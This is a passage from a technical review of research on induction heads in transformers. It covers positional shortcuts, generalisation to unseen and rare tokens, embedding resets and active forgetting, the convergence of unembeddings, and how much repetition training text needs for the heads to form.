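A separate theorem shows that training does not always reach the ideal form. If the copying part is fixed at the ideal and the whole query-key matrix is trained from zero, the matrix's cosine with the ideal matrix tends to $2/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.58, in at least one case with a single trigger and two output words. In an experiment, a similar model trained on 2,048 noisy sentences still generalised partly to unseen output words, while the fully constrained model generalised perfectly and the ordinary one failed.

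### Familiar tokens in unfamiliar positions

Another easy solution is to memorise where the answer usually is. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, prove conditions under which training leads to this positional shortcut or to an induction head. Each of their training sequences has $\ell$ filler tokens, a trigger and its output token, another $\ell$ filler tokens, and the trigger again. The model must repeat the output token.

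Because the two stretches of filler are equally long, the answer is always in the middle. With three filler tokens on each side, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5. A model can learn either "from position 9, attend to position 5" or "attend to the token after the earlier trigger". Both solve every training sequence, but only the second works when the stretches differ in length.

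What decides between them is the distribution of filler lengths. If length $\ell$ has probability $q_\ell$, the max-sum ratio is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

The ratio is 1 if all sequences have the same length, and it falls as the lengths become more varied or longer.

| Filler lengths, all equally likely | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.41 |
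| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 |

The formula follows from what the query-key matrix stores after one gradient step. Each filler length adds a separate positional link, such as from position 9 to 5 or from 11 to 6, with a strength of about $q_\ell/\ell$. All lengths strengthen the same link between a trigger and the token after its earlier occurrence, so the strength of that link is the sum of their contributions. The ratio compares the strongest positional link with this sum.

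If there are $N_{\text{trg}}$ possible triggers, each gets only a $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ share of the induction signal, while the positional links stay as strong as before. Kawata and colleagues accordingly prove that the model generalises to all positions if the ratio is below a threshold of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, and fails on some sequences if the ratio is above another threshold of the same order.

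Adding variety takes a lot of compute if most sequences are short. Suppose the threshold is exactly $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ and there are ten triggers. Equally likely lengths starting at 1 would have to run up to 12,367 to meet it, whereas those starting at 10 would only have to run up to 26. The compute needed to process a sequence grows roughly with the square of its length. Kawata and colleagues prove that the distribution that meets the threshold with the least compute per sequence uses lengths 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$ with probabilities proportional to length. With ten triggers, its mean squared filler length is 55, compared with 348 for equally likely lengths from 10 to 26. A different distribution might take less compute in total, depending on how many sequences each one needs.

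Their experiments support the theory. In the one-layer model, accuracy on shifted triggers rose as the range of training lengths widened, and more triggers required a wider range. When the model failed, it often output the token in the middle of the sequence, or the one at the earliest position where the answer had occurred in training. The researchers also trained a three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, using a standard optimiser and updating all the weights together. The same switch appeared, though less sharply.

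The theorem assumes one layer, a separate vector for each position, inputs that already include the previous token, and a single large gradient step for each of two matrices. The paper does not establish which shortcuts arise when a model represents relative distances instead. In natural text, repeated phrases return at irregular distances, so a model would rarely have such a reliable positional rule to learn. The result is best read as an explanation of how variety weakens a shortcut.

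The result also does not show that the head works for new tokens, because the test sequences use the same triggers and output tokens as training. In the paper's simplified matrix, the induction part is a list of triggers, each stored as a vector with a single 1, and these vectors do not overlap. A token that never served as a trigger would therefore get a matching score of zero from that part, even in a model that generalises perfectly to new positions.

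### How the head emerges when every token is new

Training can also produce an identity matrix that nobody built into the model. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a task in which each sequence has freshly drawn vectors. The model receives $N$ pairs, each an item followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and must output the matching label. Because the vectors change with every sequence, there are no token identities to memorise.

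The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear layer. With vectors of dimension $D$, it has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 if $D$ is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that if all the weights start at zero, training keeps them within a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever $D$ is. Within this subspace, each block of a weight matrix is zero, a multiple of the identity, a multiple of a fixed matrix that links each label's position to its item's position, or a sum of these multiples.

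The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must be unchanged as well. For a block $G$ of the gradient that compares items with items, this means that

$$E\,G\,E^{T} = G \quad \text{for every rotation or reflection } E$$

Only multiples of the identity satisfy this condition. If the weights start in the subspace, every update therefore keeps them there.

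Only three of the 19 numbers became large in training, and together they make an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the repeated item against the items that the first layer retrieved, and one outputs the label found. When the researchers trained only these three, the head emerged in much the same way, but slightly faster.

The three develop in a fixed order, beginning with the output:

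1. Before training, attention is spread evenly, so the head returns an average of the whole context. The right label makes up about $1/N$ of this average, which is enough to train the output part in a time proportional to $N$.
2. The matching part then begins to learn. The untrained first layer also passes on only a weak trace of the right item, so the gradient is of order $1/N^2$ and this stage takes a time proportional to $N^2$.
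3. Once output and matching work, the previous-item part gets a strong gradient and develops quickly.

The total time for the head to emerge is therefore quadratic in the length of the context, so doubling the number of pairs makes it take about four times as long. Kawata and colleagues found an advantage in longer sequences, but the two results are compatible. Longer sequences help in their setting because they weaken a positional shortcut, which Muşat and colleagues rule out by drawing the position vectors at random.

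The timing proof needs stronger assumptions than the subspace proof. Only the three numbers can change, all vectors are exactly orthonormal, and the repeated item always belongs to the last pair. Neither proof includes feed-forward layers, and the architecture keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding everything into one residual stream. The model outputs a vector, which the loss compares directly with the correct label. It has no vocabulary or unembeddings, so the output problem in Boix-Adserà and colleagues' copying task cannot arise.

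The two studies also differ in how varied the training data is. One uses three fixed tokens, so gradient descent has only three directions to copy, while the other uses an endless supply of new vectors, which cover every direction equally and produce the identity. A language model is between these extremes because its vocabulary is large but fixed, and some tokens are much more common than others.

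*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving three of the same researchers, takes a step towards that case. Its data mix common tokens, which have usual partners, with rare tokens, which have none. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the subspace has 28 dimensions, but training mainly used four of these, with three for the induction head and one for memorised pairs such as "Alan" and "Turing".

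The model learned the memorised pairs first, and this slowed the induction head. If a share $f_r$ of the queries are rare tokens, and a common token has an unusual partner with probability $f_v$, the memorised pairs multiply the induction head's gradient by about

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

With 5% rare tokens and 10% unusual partners, this factor is 0.145. The induction head then learns almost entirely from the one case in seven where the memorised answer is missing or wrong. Repetition within the context instead increases the gradient, making it about $b$ times as large when the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context. These results connect token frequency and repetition, both part of the report's question, to how fast an induction head forms.

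These results do not settle whether the induction head works on tokens outside training. The proof assumes that the model gets new random embeddings for the rare tokens in every sequence, so training already includes practice on unseen tokens. In a language model, a rare token keeps one embedding, which changes a little whenever the token appears. The proof also shows only that weights inside the subspace stay there. The evidence that randomly initialised weights move towards it comes from experiments.

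## Small models trained from scratch and tested on tokens they never saw

Proofs about gradient descent need heavily simplified models, but small transformers take little enough compute to train in full. Researchers can therefore keep certain tokens out of the training data and test the finished model on them. Some models handle new tokens almost perfectly, some do so early in training but later lose the ability, and some never learn to. Much of this variation seems to depend on whether the model has to output the new token or only recognise it, and on how training has changed the token vectors by the time of the test.

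### New items with familiar labels

The simplest experiments use pairs of items and labels, as the proof by Muşat and colleagues does. In induction terms, the item that reappears at the end is A and its label is B.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a network with two single-head attention layers and a feed-forward classifier on top. Each sequence contained eight item-label pairs. Each item was a random 63-dimensional vector for its class plus a little noise, and each class had one of 32 labels. To test new items, Reddy drew new class vectors and assigned them to the existing labels at random, so the network could get the right label only from the context.

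The network could solve its training task either by memorising the label of every class or by reading the label from the context. It was more likely to use the context when there were more classes, more noise within each class or more repetitions of the relevant class in the prompt. If some training sequences had their classes drawn independently, so that the final item's class was usually missing from the context, the network always ended up memorising. It learned to do both if training also included sequences with freshly drawn classes. It also did both when class frequencies fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, although it then memorised only the more common classes.

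The ability to use the context appeared suddenly. At first the network learned only to pick one of the labels in the prompt, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 8. Then accuracy on new classes jumped to 100%. At the same point, each label began to attend to the item before it, and the final item began to attend to the right label. Reddy built a reduced model whose attention had two trainable numbers, one for attending to the previous token and one for matching. It showed the same jump and the same dependence on the data, which is strong evidence that an induction head produces the ability. However, in the run that shows the change in attention, 80% of the training sequences used freshly drawn classes, so much of the network's training was on new items.

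Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used images of handwritten characters, which a frozen image-recognition network turned into vectors. Their transformer had two attention layers of eight heads each. Every sequence contained two labelled characters, drawn from 50 characters and five labels, and the labels changed at random between sequences. The model reached 99.99% accuracy and generalised well to 100 characters it had never seen. It also generalised to the two of ten possible label pairs that never appeared in training.

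Second-layer heads were responsible for this. When Singh and colleagues removed everything that the first-layer heads contributed directly to the output, while leaving the induction circuit intact, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. They also trained versions of the model with one half of the circuit fixed at its ideal behaviour from the start, so training had to build only the other half. Using more characters slowed down only matching, and using more labels slowed down only copying.

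Both studies are good evidence that a learned induction head can match an A it has never seen. Neither tests whether it can output a new B, because every label in the tests had been the right answer many times in training. The held-out pairs in Singh and colleagues' test are new combinations of familiar labels.

The new items are also easy in that their vectors come from the same random distribution, or the same frozen image network, as those of the training items. In a language model, training moves the embeddings of familiar tokens, so an untrained token's embedding can end up unlike any of them.

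In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) made both A and B new by building each prompt from freshly drawn random vectors. The last vector is noisily related to one earlier vector, and the model has to output a transformed version of the vector that followed that earlier one. The smallest setting used prompts of 8 vectors with 16 dimensions, and others used up to 1,024 vectors and models of up to 32 layers. Every model that solved the task had formed previous-token and induction heads, whose scores rose sharply as the loss fell. In the standard two-layer model, both scores came close to 1.

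The researchers then froze the inner layers of a trained model, gave it new input and output layers, and trained only those on the handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, which suggests that the circuit does not depend on the specific vectors it was trained on. But in this test, training can fit the new vectors to the old circuit, whereas an untrained token's vector in a language model is never fitted in this way. The original task also has no vocabulary, as in the proof by Muşat and colleagues, so training cannot teach the model to avoid outputting certain tokens.

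### Replacing embeddings with random vectors

*Dual Process Learning* uses random replacement vectors to test structural in-context learning in models whose embeddings change during training. Induction on an untrained token requires this ability, but mechanisms other than induction heads could also provide it. The researchers did not look for or measure induction heads, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether these heads generalise to unseen tokens.

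Their first test uses the MultiBERTs, language models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides and have public checkpoints from throughout training. The test sentences have the form "The dog is happy", where position alone reveals which word is the noun and which is the adjective. At each checkpoint, the researchers used ordinary text to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the part of speech from the model's internal state. They then applied the probe to sentences with random vectors in place of the noun and adjective. In the seventh layer, accuracy on random vectors rose early in training and then fell to chance. Accuracy in the very early and very late layers stayed near chance throughout training.

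A similar shift away from context occurred with real words. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the probe at first classified words by their position, but later classified "happy" as an adjective regardless of its position. The seventh layer's advantage over the bare embeddings also faded, more quickly for common words.

A probe is an imperfect measure of what the model has lost. Late in training, the embeddings of familiar words encode their part of speech, so a probe trained on these words can score well using the embeddings alone. If it then fails on random vectors, the model's activations may still contain the information from the context in a form the probe never learned to use.

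The second test avoids this problem because the model has to produce the answer itself. The researchers trained a six-layer model with 64 dimensions and tied embeddings on an artificial language of nouns and adjectives. Each input is a short statement, such as "dog is happy" or "is happy dog", followed by one of its two content words as a query. If the query is the noun, the answer is "happy dog dog", and if it is the adjective, the answer is "happy happy happy". The model has to identify which word is the noun and which is the adjective, then output the words themselves. One token in ten could serve as either noun or adjective, so the model sometimes needed the context to determine a token's role. Without these ambiguous tokens, no in-context solution emerged.

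With random vectors for both words, accuracy again peaked early and then fell, this time to zero. This happened for every token distribution the researchers tried, for vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and even when half of the tokens were ambiguous. In most settings, the models kept using the context for familiar tokens. Of the three explanations in the first section, a general rule fits their early behaviour, and a rule tied to trained embeddings fits their later behaviour.

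The models may have lost their ability on random vectors because the token embeddings changed during training. The embeddings begin as random vectors, so at first a new random vector looks like any other token. The embeddings of nouns and adjectives then form separate clusters far from where they started, which leaves a random vector unlike anything the rest of the network has had to process. The models lost the ability at the same time as it became possible to read the part of speech from the embeddings.

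### Rare tokens and skewed frequencies

The same experiments connect untrained tokens to rare ones. The researchers drew the nouns and adjectives from Zipf distributions, in which the $k$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/k^{\alpha}$. A larger exponent $\alpha$ makes the distribution more skewed. For a list of 10,000 tokens, the least common tenth gets the following share of all draws:

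| Exponent $\alpha$ | Share of draws for the rarest 1,000 of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 10% |
| 1.0 | 1.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.04% |

At an exponent of 1.5, the models memorised the common tokens and eventually stopped using the context. They failed on the rarest tokens, but their overall accuracy stayed high because these tokens rarely appeared. With less skew, the models kept using the context but still did badly on the least frequent tokens. Shrinking the vocabulary to 1,000 fixed the failure at 1.5, presumably because even the rarest tokens then appeared often enough.

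Skewed frequencies can help or hinder a network in learning to use the context. In Reddy's experiments, a moderate skew helped because the many rare classes were hard to memorise. Each rare class there had a fixed vector as good as any other, whereas in *Dual Process Learning* a rare token also has a poorly trained embedding. The learned rule therefore works worst on the tokens that most need a general one.

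### Tests in models that predict the next token

The researchers repeated the experiment with a four-layer GPT-2-type model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The task was close to Reddy's. The model saw eight pairs of tokens and labels and had to label a final token, with 1,600 tokens in total. In the test, two tokens appeared four times each with randomly assigned labels, and the score compared only the probabilities of labels 0 and 1. The model again learned to handle random vectors and then abruptly lost that ability, but it kept using the context for familiar tokens.

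Reddy, by contrast, reports that in-context learning did not fade in his simulations. He suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise a finite training set. Trained embeddings may also explain the difference, since Reddy's items kept their original vectors throughout. The networks, optimisers and data also differ, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference matters. But the new tokens in this experiment only had to be recognised, so difficulty in outputting them cannot fully explain the loss.

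Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with public checkpoints, was tested on the syllogism "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", where the right answer is Z. The score was the probability of Z relative to that of Y. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% during training with ordinary letters, but when a random vector replaced X, accuracy rose early and then fell below chance.

This is a poor test of induction, however. The prompt ends in "X are", and the only earlier occurrence of "X are" is followed by Y, the wrong answer. An induction head that matched both tokens would favour Y. Y also appears twice in the prompt and Z only once. Accuracy below chance might mean that the model still matches the random token correctly but fails to take the next step from Y to Z. The result does show that the model's reasoning depends on a trained embedding for X, even though the meaning of X is irrelevant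 to the answer.

### Resetting the embeddings during training

If models fail because they come to rely on trained embeddings, preventing this reliance should preserve their ability to handle unseen tokens. Active forgetting prevents it by replacing the whole embedding matrix with new random values at regular intervals, so the rest of the network has to work with vectors that carry little information. With a reset every 1,000 steps, models in the artificial noun-and-adjective task became nearly perfect on random vectors they had never encountered, for every token distribution. Models with tied embeddings could also output the new tokens.

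Resetting the embeddings throughout training prevents the model from storing anything lasting in them. Temporary forgetting addresses this by resetting them only during the first part of training. After enough resets, the models kept their ability on random vectors while they memorised the common tokens. If the resets stopped too early, the ability only sometimes survived. In the four-layer model, resets every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps preserved the ability and still allowed about 90% of the usual in-weights learning for common tokens. Stronger weight decay did not help, nor did another form of regularisation that earlier work had proposed for preserving in-context learning.

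A third version, probabilistic temporary forgetting, works on models already trained. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. At each step they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random vectors, and afterwards they restored the original embeddings.

| Accuracy of GPT-2 large on the syllogism | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 0.933 | 0.923 |
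| Random vector for X | 0.02 | 0.927 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy on random vectors well below chance. The large change occurred even though the embeddings stayed the same and the training text contained no special logic exercises. This suggests that a pretrained model can learn to tolerate uninformative embeddings with little extra training. But the answer is still a familiar letter, so the test does not show that GPT-2 can output an untrained token. The low starting score has the same two possible explanations as Pythia's.

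*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) gives each token a new random vector in every sequence, so the model has to rely entirely on which tokens occur together and repeat in the context. Given a long enough context, the model's perplexity was comparable to an ordinary language model's. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024) reports that models whose embeddings had a random component copied random strings perfectly with larger vocabularies than in training. According to *Names Don't Matter* (2026), the earlier experiments on shorter strings and smaller vocabularies gave widely varying and inconclusive results.

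### Logic problems with unseen symbols

Lazić and colleagues used a task in which the model has to write out unseen tokens repeatedly. Each problem consists of rules, facts and a query, such as "If A then B", "A" and "B?". The model applies the rules one at a time, writes down each new fact and then answers yes or no. Problems had 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules. About half the answers were yes, so always answering no would score about 50%.

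The transformers had ten layers, 60 to 75 million parameters and tied embeddings. The researchers generated new problems continuously and drew the symbols from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 tokens. They kept another 100 tokens in the vocabulary but never used them in training. After training, they replaced either the query symbol or all the symbols with these held-out tokens.

They compared ordinary transformers with transformers that had extra copy-attention heads, a variant of the identity repair by Boix-Adserà and colleagues. These heads send the input embedding of the attended token almost directly to the output, bypassing the feed-forward layers. The researchers also varied what happened to the embeddings, as the table shows.

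| Embeddings during training | Ordinary transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with even one unseen symbol | Handles one unseen symbol if training used enough symbols; fails when all are unseen |
| Frozen at their random starting values | Generalises | Generalises, with higher accuracy or from fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps throughout | Generalises if training used enough symbols | Generalises |
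| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Loses the ability when the resets stop | Generalises, except with 150 training symbols |

All the models did well on familiar symbols. When the ordinary models failed, their written reasoning left out the unseen symbol or replaced it with a familiar one, and they then usually answered no when the answer was yes. With copy attention and normally trained embeddings, the models with 600, 2,400 and 9,600 symbols could all handle one unseen symbol early in training, but only the one with 9,600 kept this ability. This pattern resembles the early rise and later loss in *Dual Process Learning*, and it suggests that training on more varied tokens makes the loss less likely.

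Like the syllogism and the noun-and-adjective task, the logic task does not measure induction heads directly. A model that solves it has to copy symbols and find them again in the context, but it also has to select applicable rules, combine facts and stop at the right point. Where copy attention helps, the added heads may be copying in place of any induction heads. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, models with a comparable module formed fewer induction heads than ordinary models. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what limits copying in general than about how far induction heads generalise.

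A side experiment tested novel pairings by using symbols made of several letters, so that the symbols were new but every token in them was familiar. Models trained on symbols of up to $n$ letters, with $n$ from two to five, did well on new symbols of the same lengths, so new combinations of familiar tokens were much easier than unseen tokens. The models did worse on symbols one letter longer. Those trained on up to two or three letters tended to cut the longer symbols short, while those trained on up to four or five had more trouble when the longer symbol began like another symbol in the problem.

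Freezing the embeddings is not a practical remedy for a language model. When Lazić and colleagues trained small models on web text, frozen embeddings raised the loss considerably, while copy attention lowered it slightly. They also found that freezing or resetting only the symbols' embeddings worked less well than doing so for the entire vocabulary, which is the opposite of what they expected and which they cannot explain. The state of the symbols' own embeddings therefore cannot be the full explanation.

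### Why the unembeddings of unseen tokens converge

Lazić and colleagues attribute the failure with several unseen symbols partly to the symbols' nearly identical unembeddings. They prove that, under certain conditions, training moves these vectors closer together.

Write $u_i$ for the unembedding of token $i$, $\phi_n$ for the model's final internal state on training example $n$, and $p_{i,n}$ for the probability that the model gives token $i$ there. The loss includes a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared unembedding weights, which is the source of the weight decay. If token $i$ is never the right answer in any of the $N$ examples, training only pushes its probability down. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

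$$u_i' = (1-\eta\lambda)\,u_i - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_n p_{i,n}\,\phi_n$$

The same equation holds for a second unseen token $j$. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the difference $\Delta = u_j - u_i$:

$$\Delta' = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\Delta - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_n (p_{j,n}-p_{i,n})\,\phi_n$$

The two probabilities come from the same softmax, so they differ only because the tokens have different logits, $\phi_n^{T}u_j$ and $\phi_n^{T}u_i$. By the mean value theorem,

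$$p_{j,n}-p_{i,n} = \tilde p_n\,\phi_n^{T}\Delta$$

for some $\tilde p_n$ between the two probabilities. Suppose that the final states have length at most $r$, and that neither token ever gets a probability above $p_{\max}$. Each term in the sum then has length at most $r^2 p_{\max}\|\Delta\|$, and so

$$\|\Delta'\| \le \left(1-\eta\lambda+\eta\, r^2 p_{\max}\right)\|\Delta\|$$

The distance therefore shrinks at every step where $r^2 p_{\max} < \lambda$. If this condition keeps holding and the learning rate does not fall towards zero, the two unembeddings become practically identical.

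The lemma requires that neither token is ever a right answer, the final states have limited length, there is some weight decay, and the model already gives unseen tokens very low probabilities. Layer normalisation, which most modern transformers use, limits the length of the final states. The result holds for ordinary gradient descent, both on the full dataset and on random batches, even if the rest of the network changes during training.

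The condition on the probabilities is strict. With layer normalisation in 1,024 dimensions and no further rescaling, $r^2$ is about 1,024, so at the weight decay of 0.001 used in the logic experiments, both tokens must have probabilities of at most about one in a million on every example.

However, the bound is looser than necessary. Substituting the expression for $p_{j,n}-p_{i,n}$ into the equation for $\Delta'$ shows that the sum itself pulls the two unembeddings together, because training pushes down the more probable token harder. For small enough steps, the distance cannot grow even without weight decay.

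This fits what Lazić and colleagues saw with AdamW, the optimiser they used, although the lemma does not apply to it. With layer normalisation, the vectors for the held-out tokens ended up pointing in nearly the same direction even without weight decay, and stronger weight decay made the effect worse. The researchers also found a weaker version in Google's open Gemma 3 models.

In a model with separate embeddings and unembeddings, this convergence would interfere only with copying, because the held-out tokens would keep distinct input vectors and an induction head might still match them. With tied embeddings, the same vectors also serve as inputs, so the tokens become hard to match as well. This explains why copy attention can handle one unseen symbol but not several.

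### The disagreement over temporary forgetting

Models in *Dual Process Learning* kept their ability on new tokens after the resets stopped, whereas ordinary transformers in the logic experiments lost it. Lazić and colleagues write that the earlier study did not consider tasks that require copying symbols. However, that study's noun-and-adjective task requires the model to output the random tokens, so the need to copy cannot fully explain the difference.

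A more likely reason is that the two studies test different vectors. The earlier study gives the model fresh random vectors at test time, so it measures whether the rest of the network can still work with uninformative embeddings. Lazić and colleagues test held-out tokens that stay in the vocabulary for 40,000 steps after the last reset, during which training pushes down their logits and makes their vectors similar to each other again. In the models with copy attention, the vectors' average cosine similarity rose back to about 0.9, and these models apparently succeeded because their attention was sharp enough to pick up the small differences that remained.

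The tasks and training schedules differ too. The noun-and-adjective task involves two new tokens and a three-token answer, whereas a logic problem can involve 20 new symbols and a long chain of reasoning in which one wrong symbol spoils the rest. The earlier study also included a search for the best reset schedule, while Lazić and colleagues tried two temporary ones. One could separate these explanations by taking an ordinary transformer from the logic experiments after the resets have stopped and giving its held-out tokens fresh random vectors. If it then solved the problems, the network would have kept the general ability and only the tokens' vectors would have deteriorated.

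## How much repetition in the training text induction heads need

The amount of repetition within each training context affects whether an induction head forms. Whether the head then works on new tokens is a separate question.

The idea that repetition of this kind drives in-context learning goes back to Chan and colleagues (2022). As Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) recount in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Chan and colleagues studied models that classify images from a few labelled examples in the context. The models relied more on these examples, and less on memorised labels, when the training data were bursty, with similar items in clusters. Variation within each class and changing class memberships had the same effect. Only a Zipf distribution of labels led to both strong in-context learning and strong in-weights learning.

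Ordinary text is bursty too. *Strategy Coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning* gives the example of rare words, which tend to occur many times in one document instead of being spread evenly over all of them. But unlike in sequences of images and labels, repetition in text is irregular, and most tokens can be predicted without it.

### Frequency and reliability

Burstiness combines how often a token returns with how often the same successor follows it again. Aoyama and colleagues measure these separately. The frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have occurred in it before. The reliability is the share of those returning tokens that are followed by a token that has already followed them. If $c(w)$ is the number of times token $w$ occurs in a sequence of length $|s|$, and $c(ab)$ is the number of times the pair $ab$ occurs, then

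$$\text{frequency} = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_{ab}\max(c(ab)-1,\,0)}{\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0)}$$

Their example is the ten-token sequence A B C D E F A B E F. The last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10.

| Returning token | Successor the first time | Successor the second time | Same pair again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Yes |
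| B | C | E | No |
| E | F | F | Yes |
| F | A | None, the sequence ends | No |

Two of the four returning tokens are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is one half. The final F lowers the reliability only because the sequence ends there, and this effect becomes negligible in long sequences.

Multiplying the two measures gives the share of tokens that copying an earlier continuation could predict, which is 2/10 in the example. For 2,048-token stretches of the Pile, the averages that Aoyama and colleagues report imply a share of about 33% with Llama 3's tokenizer and 40% with GPT-2's. Şahin and colleagues counted 31.7% in the same collection, which is close to the lower figure.

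Repetition varies a lot between collections of text. With GPT-2's tokenizer and stretches of 1,024 tokens, the average reliability is 0.54 in the Pile but only 0.14 in CC100, a collection of web text. Repetition also depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer with a small vocabulary splits more words into pieces, and each time a split word recurs, the token pairs inside it are repeated, as with "Dursley".

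### Training on natural text

Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models, most of them with two layers, on one billion tokens of English text from CC100. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. More than 95% of these contexts contained no repeated pair of tokens, so the models had almost nothing to learn induction from. With longer contexts, heads formed after fewer weight updates and their prefix-matching scores rose more steeply.

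A longer context also gives the model more tokens per update, which could explain the difference by itself. The researchers therefore fixed the context at 64 tokens and selected stretches of natural text so that a chosen proportion contained at least one repeated pair. Heads scored higher when the proportion was higher, and none formed at 30%. Heads also tended to form earlier at higher proportions (a rank correlation of −0.64). This trend was not significant, but there were too few runs to rule out a moderate effect.

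A head with an average score of 0.5 could put half its attention on the right token every time, or all of it on the right token for half the vocabulary and none for the rest. In the second case, a lack of repetition would also limit which tokens the head works on. Scores broken down by token would distinguish the two cases, but the study reports only averages over random sequences.

### When the heads form

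How soon the heads form depends on the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences per update, and the context length $C$ in tokens. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of updates $U$ before the prefix-matching score starts its sharp rise:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Three runs with these settings averaged about 3,200. With the Pythia models' settings (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about 35% but increases the number of tokens by about 30%.

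The formula fits 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this is inflated because both counts include the number of tokens per update, which varies widely between models. In a fairer test, which predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

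It may also fail for very long contexts. In further runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads seemed to form later as the context grew. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right earlier token harder to find, and that this eventually outweighs the benefit of more tokens and more repetition. They cite Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who studied how sparse attention emerges, in which a model concentrates on a few relevant positions. Longer contexts delayed learning in their associative-recall task, where the model has to retrieve an item linked to a cue. The proof by Muşat and colleagues, in which the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length, is consistent with this explanation. In their task, adding pairs makes the search harder without adding any repetition.

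### Text with controlled repetition

Aoyama and colleagues varied frequency and reliability directly by generating artificial text, using counts of which tokens follow which in CC100 and a vocabulary of 10,000. The first half of each 64-token sequence contained no repeated tokens, and the second half reused earlier tokens and token pairs at chosen rates. They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of rates.

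Heads formed only if both rates were high enough. At a frequency of 0.1, a reliability of 0.3 was sufficient. At a reliability of 0.1, no heads formed even when the frequency was 0.9. The fitted boundary, where the best head has a predicted prefix-matching score of one half, is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The required reliability is 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.16 at 0.9.

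Reliability matters more than frequency in this fit. Repeated pairs make up 9% of the text whether frequency is 0.1 and reliability 0.9 or the reverse, but heads formed only when reliability was 0.9. A head that always copied would be right 90% of the time in that text, compared with 10% in the less reliable text. Copying could still help a little in the less reliable text by raising the probability of the earlier successor to 10%, but the gain would be much smaller.

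However, the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In the generating procedure the paper describes, repeating a pair also produces a returning token, in addition to those produced by the frequency setting. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, the share of returning tokens in the second half would rise towards 0.5, so this text would contain several times as many repeated pairs as the text it is compared with. The finding that heads need some minimum reliability does not depend on this comparison, because even very frequent returns did not produce heads at a reliability of 0.1.

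The boundary does not hold for natural text. The table compares the CC100 averages, measured using GPT-2's tokenizer, to the reliability the formula would require at the same frequency.

| Context length | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability required by the formula | Induction heads in natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.48 | None |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.37 | None or very weak |
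| 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Formed |
| 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 | Formed |

Induction heads formed in natural text with a reliability of 0.07 but never in artificial text with a reliability of 0.1, probably because natural repetition is uneven. The artificial text repeats every token's pairs at the same rate, while in natural text a name or technical term may repeat its pairs almost every time and a word like "the" only rarely. A model could learn induction from the reliable cases even if the average is low. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate imitates language sensibly.

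Three other properties of the data also had an effect: whether each token affects the next, whether tokens fall into categories with similar successors, and how unequal the token frequencies are. The researchers varied these by generating text from nine artificial tables. With both repetition rates at 0.9, heads with high prefix-matching scores formed whenever each token affected the next, regardless of the other two properties. With both at 0.1, no heads formed on any of the texts. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, close to the boundary, heads formed only on the text in which each token affected the next, tokens fell into categories and token frequencies followed a Zipf distribution. Unequal token frequencies can therefore help a head to form, even though *Dual Process Learning* found that models trained on such data do worst on their rarest tokens.

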